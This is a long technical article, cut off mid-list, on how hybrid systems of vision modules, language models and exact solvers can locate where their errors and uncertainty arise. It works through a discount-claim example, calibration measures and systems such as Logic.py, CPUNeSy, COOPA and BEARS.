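# How hybrid AI systems locate their own uncertainty: learned modules, language models and exact solvers

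## What hybrid systems are and what it means to locate their uncertainty

A hybrid AI system divides a task among different kinds of programs. Learned modules, which acquire their behaviour from training examples, turn raw input such as a photograph into symbols. A language model, which learns from large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, handles ordinary written language. Exact components, such as logic solvers, proof checkers and planners, derive their output from their input by fixed rules. Uncertainty localisation means identifying which component, fact, formula or step is likely to be wrong, as well as how doubtful the final answer is.

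Organisations build hybrid systems for decisions governed by explicit rules, such as those in a regulation or an insurance policy. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of ways to couple language models with rules, leaves reading and ambiguity to the model and uses rules for anything an organisation must guarantee or justify to an auditor. The paper tests this division of work on 376 documents from 100 agreements. A language model alone, at a low-effort setting, answered single decisions correctly but did not produce a complete and exact list for any of six questions. When the model only extracted facts, and rules compiled the lists from them, the system answered all ten questions correctly.

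### The components and how each fails

A learned module turns raw data into concepts, or symbolic facts such as "pedestrian present", usually with a probability attached. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) describes a driving system whose neural network takes a dashcam image and assigns 0.9 to a red light and 0.2 to a pedestrian. A logical rule then makes the car stop for either. If the two concepts are independent, the probability of stopping is 1 − (0.1 × 0.8) = 0.92. The typical failure is a confident misperception. *VL-Calibration* (2026) sorted the wrong answers that a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) had given with high confidence, and found that invented or misperceived visual details were the largest group. A module can also learn the wrong meaning for a concept and still produce correct decisions in training, which researchers call a reasoning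 shortcut.

The language model translates a sentence into a formal language that a solver can read, and the result is called a formalisation. Some bad translations are easy to catch. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a January 2024 model that used a nonexistent function when translating a legal statement into code, so the code did not run. For three other statements, the code ran and looked plausible but was wrong, and the errors were noticed only while the paper was being written. *From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment* (2026) reports a similar split in rules that a model wrote from health insurance documents. In 73.5% of the failures, a rule fired but did not represent the correct logic, because the model had left out a relevant attribute. In the other 26.5%, rules were missing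 and none fired, which is easier to notice.

An exact component takes in facts and formulas and outputs what follows from them, often with a proof. It is sound if everything it derives follows from its inputs. *Neurosymbolic AI* (Szeider, 2026), a tutorial on solvers and language models, reports that modern solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables. The first drawback Szeider lists is that someone has to state the problem formally before the solver can run, and most people who know what they want cannot do this.

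Soundness therefore does not guarantee faithfulness, the property of a formalisation that it means what the original text means. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) draws this distinction for a system that compiles eligibility rules into formulas for an SMT solver, a program that checks whether logical and arithmetic conditions can hold together. The guarantee covers the execution of the compiled formula, but not whether that formula represents the legislation. Errors from bad formalisation can outweigh the benefit of exact reasoning. *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (2025) reports that translating problems for an SMT solver raised accuracy by 34.8% on ProofWriter and lowered it by 44.5% on FOLIO, two collections of logical reasoning tasks.

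Solvers are software and contain bugs. *Once4All* (2025), a tool that tests SMT solvers with generated formulas, found 43 confirmed bugs in three solvers. Most were crashes, which produce no answer, but four were soundness bugs, which can make a solver return a wrong one. For a rule with three conditions, a solver bug is much less likely to cause an error than a misread form.

### The discount claim

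Suppose an office applies the written rule "students or people over 65 with low income get the discount". Applicants fill in a paper form with their student status, age and yearly income, and the office counts an income below 15,000 euros as low. A vision module reads the scanned form, a language model translates the rule, and a solver combines the two into a decision.

The rule has two possible groupings:

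- Narrow reading: student OR (over 65 AND low income)
- Broad reading: (student OR over 65) AND low income

Suppose further that the office means the broad reading, so that students also need a low income.

A 61-year-old woman who is not a student applies for a discount with an income of 12,000 euros. The vision module misreads her age as 67, so the solver receives "over 65" and "low income" and grants a discount she isn't entitled to. The grouping of the rule doesn't affect this error, because both readings accept a 67-year-old with that income and refuse a 61-year-old who is not a student.

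A 22-year-old student then applies with an income of 30,000 euros. The vision module reads every field correctly, but the language model has written down the narrow reading, and the solver grants this discount too. In both cases the solver's conclusion follows from its inputs, so an engineer who inspected only its proof would find every step valid.

A misread digit spoils one claim, but the wrong grouping stays in the system and spoils every claim from a student whose income is not low. Those students account for two of the eight combinations of student status, age over 65 and low income, and the two formulas agree on the other six. An office that tested the system only on pensioners could run thousands of claims without seeing the error.

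### How doubtful, where, and without whose help

Suppose the vision module assigns probability 0.7 to the age 67 and 0.3 to 61, and everything else about the woman's claim is certain. She then qualifies with probability 0.7. Now suppose the system is sure of everything on the student's form but assigns 0.7 to the narrow reading and 0.3 to the broad one. He also qualifies with probability 0.7. The two answers are equally uncertain, but the first calls for rechecking a digit and the second for asking whoever wrote the rule which reading they intended. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between quantification, which attaches a calibrated risk to each prediction, and localisation, which identifies the relatively uncertain places.

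A hybrid system can locate its uncertainty coarsely or finely. It may name a component (the vision module), a concept ("over 65"), a formula (the translated rule) or a step, such as the line in the language model's reasoning where it attached "with low income" to the pensioners alone. Finer locations are more useful to a reviewer but harder to get right, partly because the available signals are seldom at the level needed. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, point out that a component may produce a score for a single word or step while decisions concern a whole response or run, so someone has to aggregate the scores or apply a threshold.

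A separate question is whether a system can find the fault without outside labels, meaning correct answers supplied by people. Simply asking the model works badly. In *VERDICT* (2026), a study of data extraction from documents, a model judged with yes or no whether each extracted value was right. Its judgement was correct for 69.1% of the fields, against a base rate of 60.0%. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) queried vision-language models five times per document and found that agreement among the answers was no better a guide to correctness than a single stated confidence. Repeated queries expose errors that vary from run to run, but a model that misreads a particular 1 as a 7 tends to do so every time.

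Work on these questions goes by several names, and a search for one will miss much of the work filed under the others. Wen and colleagues use the term uncertainty localisation. *ConformaDecompose* (2026) uses the same term differently, for gradually narrowing calibration data to the neighbourhood of one prediction. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, 2024) describes models that are "aware" of ambiguity in the concepts they have learned, so that users can distrust the poor ones. Research on doubtful translations into logic uses the term autoformalisation uncertainty, and research on how uncertainty passes between components uses uncertainty propagation. Failure attribution means identifying, after a failed run, which component and step caused the failure. Handschuh and colleagues observe that the systems' names vary too, with the same coupling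 of model and rules called different things in agent frameworks, guardrail toolkits and neuro-symbolic research.

### Measures of doubt

Entropy measures how widely a probability distribution spreads over its possible outcomes. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and its unit is the bit. An even choice between the ages 61 and 67 has an entropy of 1 bit, a 70–30 split 0.88 bits, and a 99–1 split 0.08 bits.

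Entropy can be a misleading guide to where a language model made a mistake, because a spread-out distribution over words may reflect only a choice of phrasing. Wen and colleagues show a response about players swapping positions in which the model began its last sentence with "At", a word it had given a probability of only 0.252. The alternatives "After" and "Now" would have led to the same statement. The mistake came earlier, where the model wrote "left" instead of "right" with a probability of 0.773.

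Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the observed frequency of being right. Among all answers with confidence 0.8, about 80% should be correct. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, measure departures from this ideal in two ways. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the cases into bins by confidence, ten in their study, and averages the gap between mean confidence and share correct, with larger bins counting for more:

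ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share correct in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|

where n_b is the number of cases in bin b and N the total. If a module reads 60 fields at confidence 0.9 and gets 48 right, and 40 fields at confidence 0.6 and gets 24 right, the gaps are 0.1 and 0, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. It punishes bold errors: a wrong reading at confidence 0.9 adds 0.81 to the sum, one at 0.6 only 0.36.

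AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well uncertainty scores rank errors above correct cases. It is the probability that a randomly chosen error scores higher than a randomly chosen correct case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two errors score 0.9 and 0.4 and two correct cases score 0.5 and 0.1, the error scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of an error and a correct case, so the AUROC is 0.75.

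Good calibration does not guarantee good ranking, or the reverse. A module that reports confidence 0.9 for every field and is right nine times in ten has an ECE of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5, so its confidence scores can't help find the wrong fields. A module that reports 0.99 for every correct field and 0.98 for every wrong one ranks perfectly but is badly calibrated, because every field given 0.98 is wrong. Ranking usually matters more for locating faults within one system, but calibration becomes essential once a program has to judge whether a doubtful digit or a doubtful formula is more likely to be wrong. Wang and Zhang compared 24 methods of estimating confidence from a model's visible output alone, across four models and four question sets, and found that no method was best throughout.

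In selective prediction, a system answers when its uncertainty score is below a threshold and otherwise abstains, typically by passing the case to a person. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and risk is the error rate among those. If a system decides 100 claims and gets ten wrong, its risk at full coverage is 10%. If it instead abstains on the 20 most uncertain claims, and these include eight of the ten errors, coverage falls to 80% and risk to 2 in 80, or 2.5%. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every possible threshold.

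Jin and colleagues show how much the quality of the score matters. On invoices and advertising order forms, the confidence signals available from the vision-language models alone had AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.74. A combined score, which separately assesses whether the value is legible, whether it is in the field's usual position and whether it passes checks such as net plus tax equals gross, reached 0.90 to 0.99. When at most 10% of approved fields could be wrong, the models' own signals allowed 0.1% to 7.0% of fields to be approved automatically, while the combined score allowed 49% to 72%. That error limit would still be lax for an office that pays out money. The combined score also depends on past documents with known correct values, so it only partly resolves the question of outside labels.

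### Missing knowledge and ambiguous input

Researchers call uncertainty epistemic if the system could remove it by learning more. For example, a vision module trained on few handwritten sevens will be uncertain when it classifies one, and more training examples would help. Other uncertainty comes from the input. If an ink blot covers the digit, no amount of training will recover it from the scan.

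The discount rule is ambiguous in the latter way. *FOL-Proof* (2026), which describes a method for checking translations into logic, starts from the observation that sentences often have no unique logical form. A better language model might guess the office's intention more often, but the wording does not specify it. Whether uncertainty is irreducible therefore always depends on what the system may consult. Asking the office would settle the grouping, and asking the applicant would settle the blot. Xia and colleagues account for this by recording what each expression of uncertainty is about, and they separate doubt about an output from doubt about whether the request was specified well enough.

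A model's confidence in its translation doesn't show that the original sentence was clear. In *Zero and Few-shot Semantic Parsing with Ambiguous Inputs*, Stengel-Eskin, Rawlins and Van Durme (2023) gave language models sentences with two valid logical forms and counted how often both appeared among a model's five most probable outputs. For most models and most types of ambiguity, they never did. With "the man saw the boy with the telescope", where either person may have the telescope, the models tended to put nearly all the probability on one form. With "the man drank and ate or swam", they came closer to an even split. The discount rule contains both kinds of ambiguity. Those models are now obsolete, and translation has improved greatly since. Szeider reports that an agent built on a 2025 model solved all 101 problems in a benchmark of constraint puzzles described in words, but his group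 had first clarified 31 ambiguous descriptions and corrected 19 reference solutions. An office that feeds its own regulations into a solver will rarely have had anyone clarify them first.

### What a good localiser must do

A localiser should rank the real fault high. Wen and colleagues tested this on 300 responses with known wrong steps for each combination of model and task. They measured how often the tenth of a response that a method rated most suspicious contained the first wrong step. Scoring each step by its lowest word probability succeeded in 15% to 27% of cases, and their own best method succeeded in 34% to 45%. Choosing at random would succeed in about 10%, so even the best method is a modest aid. They focused on the first wrong step because a model can build on an early mistake with full confidence, which makes the later steps look sound.

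A localiser should also leave sound parts unflagged, which is harder than a good AUROC suggests because most parts are sound. Suppose a thousand discount claims contain 3,000 field readings, 30 of them wrong. If the localiser flags 27 of the wrong readings and 5% of the correct ones, the office gets about 175 flags, about 150 of them false alarms. That may be acceptable, since the alternative is to read all 3,000 fields, but a clerk who finds nothing wrong five times out of six may stop looking carefully.

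Finally, localising has to take less work than checking everything. The discount office has one formula and thousands of readings. A person can check the formula once by hand and protect every later claim from a wrong grouping, so an automatic warning saves labour on the readings. In a system that translates a new rule for every case, one check no longer covers all the cases, and a localiser is as necessary for the formulas as for the digits.

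## How work is divided between learned, language and exact components

An exact component exposes another component's mistake only if the mistake breaks a rule that the exact component applies. If the discount system requires ages to be below 120, it can detect an age misread as 670 but not one misread as 67. The division of work determines which mistakes such rules can expose. In the simplest arrangement, a learned module reads the input and fixed rules produce the decision. In other systems, a language model translates text for a solver, proposes answers for an exact checker, or chooses which solver to call. In some systems it also supplies facts during a proof.

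### Perception feeding fixed rules

NeurASP, a system from 2020, solves Sudoku puzzles from pictures. A neural network turns each digit image into a probability distribution over digits, and a logic solver completes the grid using rules written by a person. Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026) report in *Position* that NeurASP's completed grids all obeyed the rules after 25 training examples. A network that learned the rules from data needed 216,000 examples to do comparably well on familiar puzzles. Learned rules can also fail when the puzzles change. SATNet, another system that learns the rules, solved 98.3% of puzzles that showed 31 to 42 digits, the same range as its training puzzles, but only 3.2% of puzzles that showed 17 to 34.

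NeurASP's perfect score means that its solutions follow the rules, given the digits the network read. If a reading puts two 5s in one row, the solver rules it out. But if the network reads a 3 as an 8 and the clues are still consistent, the solver returns a valid solution to the wrong puzzle. Sudoku clues constrain one another heavily, so many misreadings cause a contradiction. The discount form's three fields are unrelated, so any plausible age passes. If the form also asked for a date of birth, a rule comparing it with the age would catch the woman's misread 67.

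The module in front of the rules can be a language model too. Chalkidis, Hershcovich and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment*, describe a chatbot for Danish Covid-19 guidance in which the model interprets messages and a rule engine determines what may happen next. They are applying the design to study grants for students with disabilities. Legal experts highlight passages of the 21-page guideline and link them to a graph of permitted and required steps. The engine blocks steps taken out of order, such as setting a deadline for medical information before anyone has requested it. It can't detect when the model misunderstands an applicant's message. But because people write the rules, a language model can't introduce errors in how "or" and "and" are grouped.

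### A language model that translates for a solver

In 2023 three systems, Logic-LM, SatLM and LINC, had a language model write the formulas and a solver or theorem prover derive the answer. LINC used provers for first-order logic, which can express statements about all or some members of a group. SatLM used a solver to plan and execute all of the reasoning, and Logic-LM could return solver errors to the model for revision. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *CPUNeSy*, observe that later systems added repair loops but still accepted any formal problem once it was written, whether or not the source text supported its premises.

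*Logic.py* (Kesseli, O'Hearn and Cabral, 2025) shows a large gain from this design on ZebraLogicBench, a set of 1,000 puzzles in which clues such as "Alice is not in the second house" determine who lives where and owns what. The language model first writes a data structure for the solution, for instance six houses, each with a unique number and a unique name from a given list, and then a function that states each clue as a condition on that structure. A conversion program turns both into C code, and CBMC, a tool for finding bugs in C programs, searches for a solution that meets every condition. The model therefore has to interpret the clues but not search for the solution. Llama 3.1 70B solved 24.9% of the puzzles on its own and 91.4% in this arrangement. On the hard puzzles, its score rose from 6% to 89%.

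Two kinds of translation error stop the Logic.py pipeline: syntax errors, which prevent the code from being converted, and contradictory conditions, which leave CBMC without a solution. The system then starts again from the beginning, without telling the model what went wrong. If a condition is too loose, the pipeline doesn't stop, and the solver returns one of several permitted solutions. Kesseli and colleagues note that the solver could reveal the looseness by searching for another solution, but their prototype doesn't do this.

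Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues (2026) added that check in *From Natural Language to Exact Cover*. Their system requires one formal constraint per clue, which reveals any clue the model left out, and then uses the solver to count the solutions. If there are none, the system prompts the model to relax a constraint, and if there are several, to tighten one. This feedback raised the share of puzzles solved with Qwen3-30B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model, from 92.7% to 95.0%. With Devstral Small 2, the model that scored highest, the share stayed at 97.9%.

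A unique solution can still be wrong. If a puzzle has two houses and the clue "Alice lives to the left of Bob", and the model writes "right" for "left", exactly one arrangement satisfies the constraint, but it is the wrong one. Testing for uniqueness also requires knowing in advance that the puzzle has one solution. No comparable test exists for the discount rule, because both groupings are grammatical, consistent and give a definite decision on every claim.

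### A language model that proposes and a checker that decides

Checking an answer is often far easier than finding one. Completing a Sudoku may take a long search, but checking a finished n × n grid takes a number of steps proportional to n². Kong and colleagues base a general design on this difference. A learned proposer suggests an answer, and an exact verifier tests it against a set of constraints. If the answer fails, the verifier returns where and why it failed, such as two cells in row 3 that share the value 5, and the proposer tries again. After a fixed number of failures, the system switches to a complete solver, which always finds a solution or proves that none exists.

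This arrangement catches and locates every violation of C, whatever its cause, and this precise feedback makes repair effective. For delivery routes with time windows, Kong and colleagues cite a learned method whose proposals broke a constraint in 38.22% of cases, and a later one that reduced this to 0.03% within ten rounds of refinement. The arrangement does not detect when a constraint is missing from C or written incorrectly.

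The design is part of a broader argument about settings where constraints are strict and can be stated, checking takes little computation, and violations have serious consequences. Accuracy is measured over many outputs, so even 99.9% accuracy doesn't establish that a particular output is correct. More computation raises the average but doesn't remove this problem, and a model that checks its own answer applies the same fallible judgement again. Kong and colleagues conclude that a system should be called certified only if every output passes a symbolic check before reaching the user. In their design, every answer has either passed the verifier or come from the complete solver, so it satisfies the constraints C no matter how bad the proposer is. They say a purely neural system would refute their position if it violated constraints in fewer than 1% of cases on an unfamiliar test set registered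 in advance.

They consider the objection that learned verifiers, or language models that translate claims into formal logic, may become good enough to make this machinery unnecessary. They reply that a learned judge sometimes accepts wrong answers, so its approval is only probable evidence. They count a translator that feeds a sound proof checker as an instance of their own design, because the checker still decides whether a proof is valid. In their view, translation widens the range of problems that exact checkers can handle but doesn't replace the checkers.

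The reply successfully defends sound checking, but it doesn't ensure that C matches what the user asked for. This gap doesn't show in Sudoku because the constraints are the same for every puzzle and a person can write them down once. If a language model writes C anew for each request, the guarantee covers only the model's version of the request. In the discount office, the checker would certify the grant to the student with 30,000 euros because the grant satisfies the narrow formula. Kong and colleagues list three ways in which models misuse tools: they answer without calling the tool, translate the problem wrongly, or discard a correct result. A compulsory final check fixes the first and last of these, but not the wrong translation.

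Some of the paper's examples also do not meet its own standard. It counts a coding system among its successes because feedback from tests raised GPT-4's score on a set of programming problems from 80% to 91%. GPT-4 wrote the tests itself, and a program can pass a finite set of tests and still be wrong.

### Controlling what enters the exact store

CPUNeSy, the system by Li, Qiu and colleagues, moves part of the checking to the point where a language model writes premises for the solver. Each premise is either a fact or a rule of the form "if these conditions hold, then this follows". A program that Li and colleagues call a certificate gate decides what may enter the store:

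1. The language model reads the source and proposes facts and rules, each with the evidence for it. In most of the experiments it does so twice, and the system abstains if the two readings disagree.
2. The gate rejects a proposal that has the wrong form or that the cited source doesn't support. It also rejects any proposed fact that only a rule is allowed to establish.
3. The gate records each accepted premise with its evidence and the log of the check. It leaves out of the working store any premise that the others already imply.
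4. The solver derives an answer, and the gate checks every step of the derivation against the current store. A missing link, an invalid step or a derivation over the length limit leads to rejection.
5. The gate attaches the complete derivation to the answer, along with a list of the premises on which it depends.

Because of the restriction in step 2, "entitled" can enter the store only through a rule, so the model has to supply the student status, age or income from which entitlement follows. Otherwise, a model that had already guessed the answer could write "this applicant is entitled to the discount" into the store as a fact, and the solver would derive it.

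The list of dependencies in step 5 lets a clerk trace a wrong answer to a few possible causes. For the 61-year-old woman, it would contain the age 67, the low income and the rule for people over 65, and the clerk could compare each with the form or the regulation. For the student, it would contain only his student status and the rule that students get the discount. His income would be missing, which should alert anyone who knows that students need a low income too. When someone deletes a bad premise, the system also removes every stored conclusion that depended on it, so an office that corrects the student rule can find the earlier decisions it needs to review. Li and colleagues prove that the design removes these conclusions, but they don't measure how much faster people find faults with the record, and not every version in their experiments saved complete records.

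The weak point is the check in step 2 that the source supports a premise. For contracts, a language model performs this check, and it can share the misunderstanding of the model that proposed the premise. Li and colleagues tested this check on ContractNLI, a set of questions about whether a contract supports a statement. They kept the model's readings fixed and added the check to a system that already required two readings to agree. With DeepSeek, 252 wrong answers had passed the agreement requirement, and the check withheld 63 of them, along with 51 correct answers. With a model called Seed, it withheld 8 of 128 wrong answers, along with 14 correct ones. A learned check like this can therefore be useful, but it missed most of the wrong answers with both models.

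On 240 legal questions that required two to four steps of inference, the solver accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The best method without a solver answered 87.9% correctly, a solver with a single reading and no gate 98.8%, and the full arrangement 97.1%. The full arrangement gave no wrong answers among the 233 questions it answered and abstained on seven. Li and colleagues express the trade as a condition under which the more cautious policy pays:

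2 × (cost of a wrong answer) > 6 × (cost of an abstention) + 145,422 × (cost of a token)

If tokens (the words or parts of words that the model processes) are cheap, the cautious policy is worthwhile once a wrong answer costs more than three times as much as an abstention. An office easily meets this condition if an abstention takes a few minutes of a clerk's time and a wrong grant costs hundreds of euros.

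### A language model that chooses the solver

MCP Solver, a program by Stefan Szeider, gives a language model access to several solvers and lets the model decide whether to use them. TU Wien's *Neurosymbolic AI and Solver-LLM Integration* (2025) lists solvers for Boolean logic, arithmetic conditions, answer-set rules and general constraints. The model builds a problem description from numbered items, each a constraint or definition. Its six commands add, replace or delete an item, show or clear the description, and solve the problem. In the version for MiniZinc, a language for constraint problems, the program checks the grammar and data types after each edit. If an item is invalid, the program rejects it and reports the line and column of the error, so the model can correct that item without rewriting the rest.

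Szeider gives the example of finding the shortest tour of Austria's nine provincial capitals. The model wrote the constraints, and the solver returned a route of 1,564 km and proved that no shorter one exists. If the model had omitted the line that makes all stops different, the remaining lines would still have passed the checks. The solver would then have proved that a "tour" was optimal even though it did not have to visit every capital. Szeider's accuracy figures come from a related system, CP-Agent, in which the model writes and runs Python code and can revise it after seeing the result. CP-Agent solved the whole constraint benchmark mentioned earlier, while the best fixed sequence of prompts solved about 70% of it.

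COOPA, a system for planning and optimisation problems, tries to find such errors before any solver runs. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *COOPA*, have a language model write three formulations of a problem in turn. After each one, the model scores the parameters, variables, objective and constraints from 0 to 100 and explains the scores, and it uses this criticism for the next attempt. The system keeps the formulation whose lowest score is highest:

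M* = arg maxᵢ minⱼ cᵢⱼ

where cᵢⱼ is the score of formulation i on part j. The minimum matters because one wrong part is enough to spoil the whole formulation. In one example, five workers with different speeds must each take one of five stations on an assembly line, and the question asks for the greatest capacity. The first formulation maximised the sum of the speeds, which gives 28 pieces a minute, although the slowest station limits the line. The model gave its objective 30 points and every other part at least 95. The next formulation maximised the speed of the slowest station and led to the correct answer, 5.

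COOPA locates uncertainty in individual parts of a formulation. It also attaches a quotation from the problem to each part, but the quotation helped less in this case because the wrong objective was paired with the right sentence, about maximising "overall production capacity". Across eight language models and three problem sets, choosing by confidence raised average accuracy from 61.8% to 64.8%. It corrected 181 wrong answers but replaced 95 right answers with wrong ones. The weakest model gained 8.9 percentage points and the strongest, GPT-5.2, lost 0.1, so a model's criticism of its own formulations may matter less as models improve. COOPA cost $0.138 per problem, about seven times as much as the cheapest system compared.

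COOPA then sends the chosen formulation to one of four solving programs. A car-design problem with three competing goals shows how this step can go wrong. A rival system, which always uses the solver Gurobi, put guessed limits on two of the goals, and Gurobi correctly reported that no design could meet them. The system then dropped both goals, minimised weight alone and obtained an optimal design with the force on the passenger at its legal maximum. Gurobi solved this reduced problem correctly, but its output didn't show that two of the three goals were missing. COOPA chose an evolutionary search instead and returned 100 designs with different compromises. An evolutionary search can't prove that no better designs exist, so the choice of solver also determines what kind of guarantee comes with the answer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for automatic choice is thin, since 91.1%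 of all calls in their tests went to the same program.

### When a solver helps and when it hurts

The experiments by Skaisgiris and colleagues allow a direct comparison by difficulty. They sorted the 1,000 puzzles by the number of possible ways to fill in the solution, which is (N!)ᴹ for N houses and M properties. *ZebraLogic*, the 2025 paper that introduced the puzzles, had already found that language models' accuracy falls steeply as the puzzles grow, even for larger models. With Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the percentages of puzzles solved were:

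| Possible solutions | Model alone | Logic-LM | Logic.py | Exact cover with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10³ | 99.4 | 95.3 | 95.9 | 98.4 |
| 10³ to 10⁶ | 95.7 | 87.1 | 88.6 | 97.5 |
| 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | 55.0 | 74.5 | 85.0 | 92.5 |
| 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁸ | 6.5 | 66.0 | 75.0 | 88.5 |

On the smallest puzzles, every solver-based method did slightly worse than the model alone, because translation adds a chance of error to a task the model can already do. On the largest, the model alone almost always failed, partly because each answer was capped at about 4,000 tokens. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, solved 33.5% of the largest puzzles in the table with the exact-cover method and feedback. It solved 94.2% of a still larger group when the cap was about 30,000 tokens. Models trained to reason at length have also narrowed the gap with solver-based methods. As of June 2026, the best unaided model on the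 public leaderboard, o3-mini from January 2025, scored 91.7%, about the same as Logic.py with a much weaker model.

Long text that needs little inference favours using the language model alone. On ContractNLI, Seed and DeepSeek answered about 80% of the questions correctly when they reasoned in words. Li and colleagues, who ran Logic-LM as a comparison for CPUNeSy, report that it scored zero with both models. Random guessing would do better than zero, so Logic-LM's output probably failed to run or to parse. CPUNeSy raised Seed to 81.4% and lowered DeepSeek to 70.9%, counting abstentions as errors. When CPUNeSy sent the questions it had abstained on back to the same model for an ordinary answer, the scores rose to 84.9% and 83.3%, but the additional answers had no certificate. These results, and the opposite effects of SMT translation on ProofWriter and FOLIO, suggest that a solver is worth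 using when the inference is hard and the translation is easy. The discount rule needs only one short inference, so a solver would add little accuracy there, and its main benefit would be a derivation that a clerk can inspect.

The pattern of a model's reading errors also matters. On the 240 legal questions, CPUNeSy improved on the better solver-free method for two models whose errors varied between readings, and made no difference for a third. For DeepSeek and Qwen2.5-72B, which tended to repeat errors and so pass the agreement test, accuracy fell by 7.9 percentage points.

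In October 2025, TU Wien's page listed when to delegate reasoning to a solver among its research questions. Li and colleagues suggest looking at how many rule applications a question needs, whether the stored premises cover it, and whether reading errors repeat. A model that decides for itself whether to call a solver would have to judge these factors in advance. Li and colleagues worked them out after the runs had finished, so it remains untested whether a system could use them to make that decision.

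## When a learned module hands wrong concepts to correct logic

In a neurosymbolic predictor, a neural network identifies concepts in an input, and given rules turn those concepts into a decision, such as "stop" or "grant". Engineers often train the network only on final decisions because labelling every concept in every image is expensive. This training can lead to reasoning shortcuts, in which the network gives a concept the wrong meaning while the decisions stay correct.

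### How labels train the network

The standard model of such a predictor is

p(y | x) = Σ_c p(y | c, K) p(c | x)

Here x is the input, y is the label and K is the knowledge, given as rules. Each c is one complete assignment of values to the concepts, such as "red light, no pedestrian". The factor p(c | x) is the probability the network gives that assignment for the image. The factor p(y | c, K) comes from the rules, and with strict rules it is 1 if the assignment leads to y and 0 if it doesn't. The sum is then the total probability of all assignments that lead to the label. In the earlier dashcam example, the 0.92 for stopping is the sum of 0.72 for a red light alone, 0.02 for a pedestrian alone and 0.18 for both.

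*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a tutorial on this subject, compares four ways of building such a system:

- DeepProbLog computes the sum exactly, after compiling the rules into a compact circuit.
- The semantic loss is a training penalty on concept assignments that contradict the label. The network then predicts without the rules, so its output can break them.
- Logic tensor networks replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1.
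- Abductive learning works backwards from the correct label. It finds the assignment closest to the network's guess that would produce that label, and trains the network on it.

In all four, training rewards the network for concepts that lead to the correct label. If several assignments lead there, training does not favor the true one.

### Why correct decisions do not fix the concepts

In the dashcam example, a network that outputs "red light" whenever an image contains either a red light or a pedestrian gets every decision right, and can be fully confident. More images don't help, even if they include every combination of lights and pedestrians, because the rule treats the two concepts alike. The error appears when someone reuses the network with a different rule. If the new rule lets an ambulance cross red lights in an emergency, the network would also let the ambulance drive on when there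 are pedestrians in the road.

A small arithmetic task makes it possible to count the shortcuts. In MNIST-Half, a network sees pairs of handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and learns only from their sums. The training pairs are 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two sums fix the readings of 0 and 1, but the other two allow three solutions:

| Image shows | Correct reading | First shortcut | Second shortcut |
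|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

All three give the right answer on every training pair. On the new pair 3 + 4, the shortcuts give 5 and 3 instead of 7.

The tutorial states the general result as a theorem, which assumes that the label depends on the input only through the true concepts. Under this assumption, a predictor fits the data as well as possible if and only if it gives the true label probabilities for practically every input. If the rules turn two different sets of concept probabilities into the same label probabilities, more than one way of reading the concepts meets this condition, and even unlimited labelled data can't determine which is right.

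Label accuracy alone can't put a useful limit on concept error. If every image shows either a pedestrian or a red light but not both, a network that swaps the two gets both concepts wrong in every image. The system still always stops, so its label accuracy is the same as with a correct network. Any guarantee based only on label errors would have to hold for both networks, so it couldn't rule out a concept error of 100%.

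The discount office would face this problem if it trained its form reader on old forms and their outcomes. The intended rule, (student OR over 65) AND low income, treats "student" and "over 65" alike, so the form reader could swap them without changing any decision. A 22-year-old student with a low income would correctly get the discount, but his letter would wrongly say that he is over 65. Under the narrow reading, the swap would cause errors in training, because a student with a high income qualifies and someone over 65 with a high income does not.

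Shortcuts do no harm if the office only needs correct decisions under an unchanged rule. They matter once it has to explain decisions, reuse the module or verify a property stated in terms of the concepts. The most direct remedy is to label the concepts themselves. Training on a second task, such as deciding on a pensioners' benefit for which student status is irrelevant, can also help. According to Marconato and colleagues, remedies that need no extra labels reduce the number of shortcuts but can't prevent them in every application.

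### How BEARS makes the ambiguity visible

BEARS, short for "BE Aware of Reasoning Shortcuts", leaves the ambiguity in place and tries to make the network's confidence reflect it. Marconato and colleagues require the system to be confident about concepts that shortcuts don't affect and uncertain about those they do, while keeping its label accuracy and not needing expensive concept labels.

Two networks can confuse pedestrians and red lights in opposite ways, with the first classifying both as "red light" and the second classifying both as "pedestrian". When shown a pedestrian, each network is certain, but they disagree. Averaging their outputs gives probability 0.5 to "red light only" and 0.5 to "pedestrian only", an entropy of 1 bit. Both assignments lead to "stop", so the decision remains certain, while the average is uncertain about the two concepts that the labels do not distinguish.

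BEARS generalises this example in four steps.

1. It starts from an ideal. Among all networks with high label accuracy, choose the one with the greatest entropy H(C | G), where G stands for the true concepts and C for the concepts the network reports. This network spreads its probability over every reading that the labels allow. Nobody can compute this quantity directly, because the true concepts are unknown.
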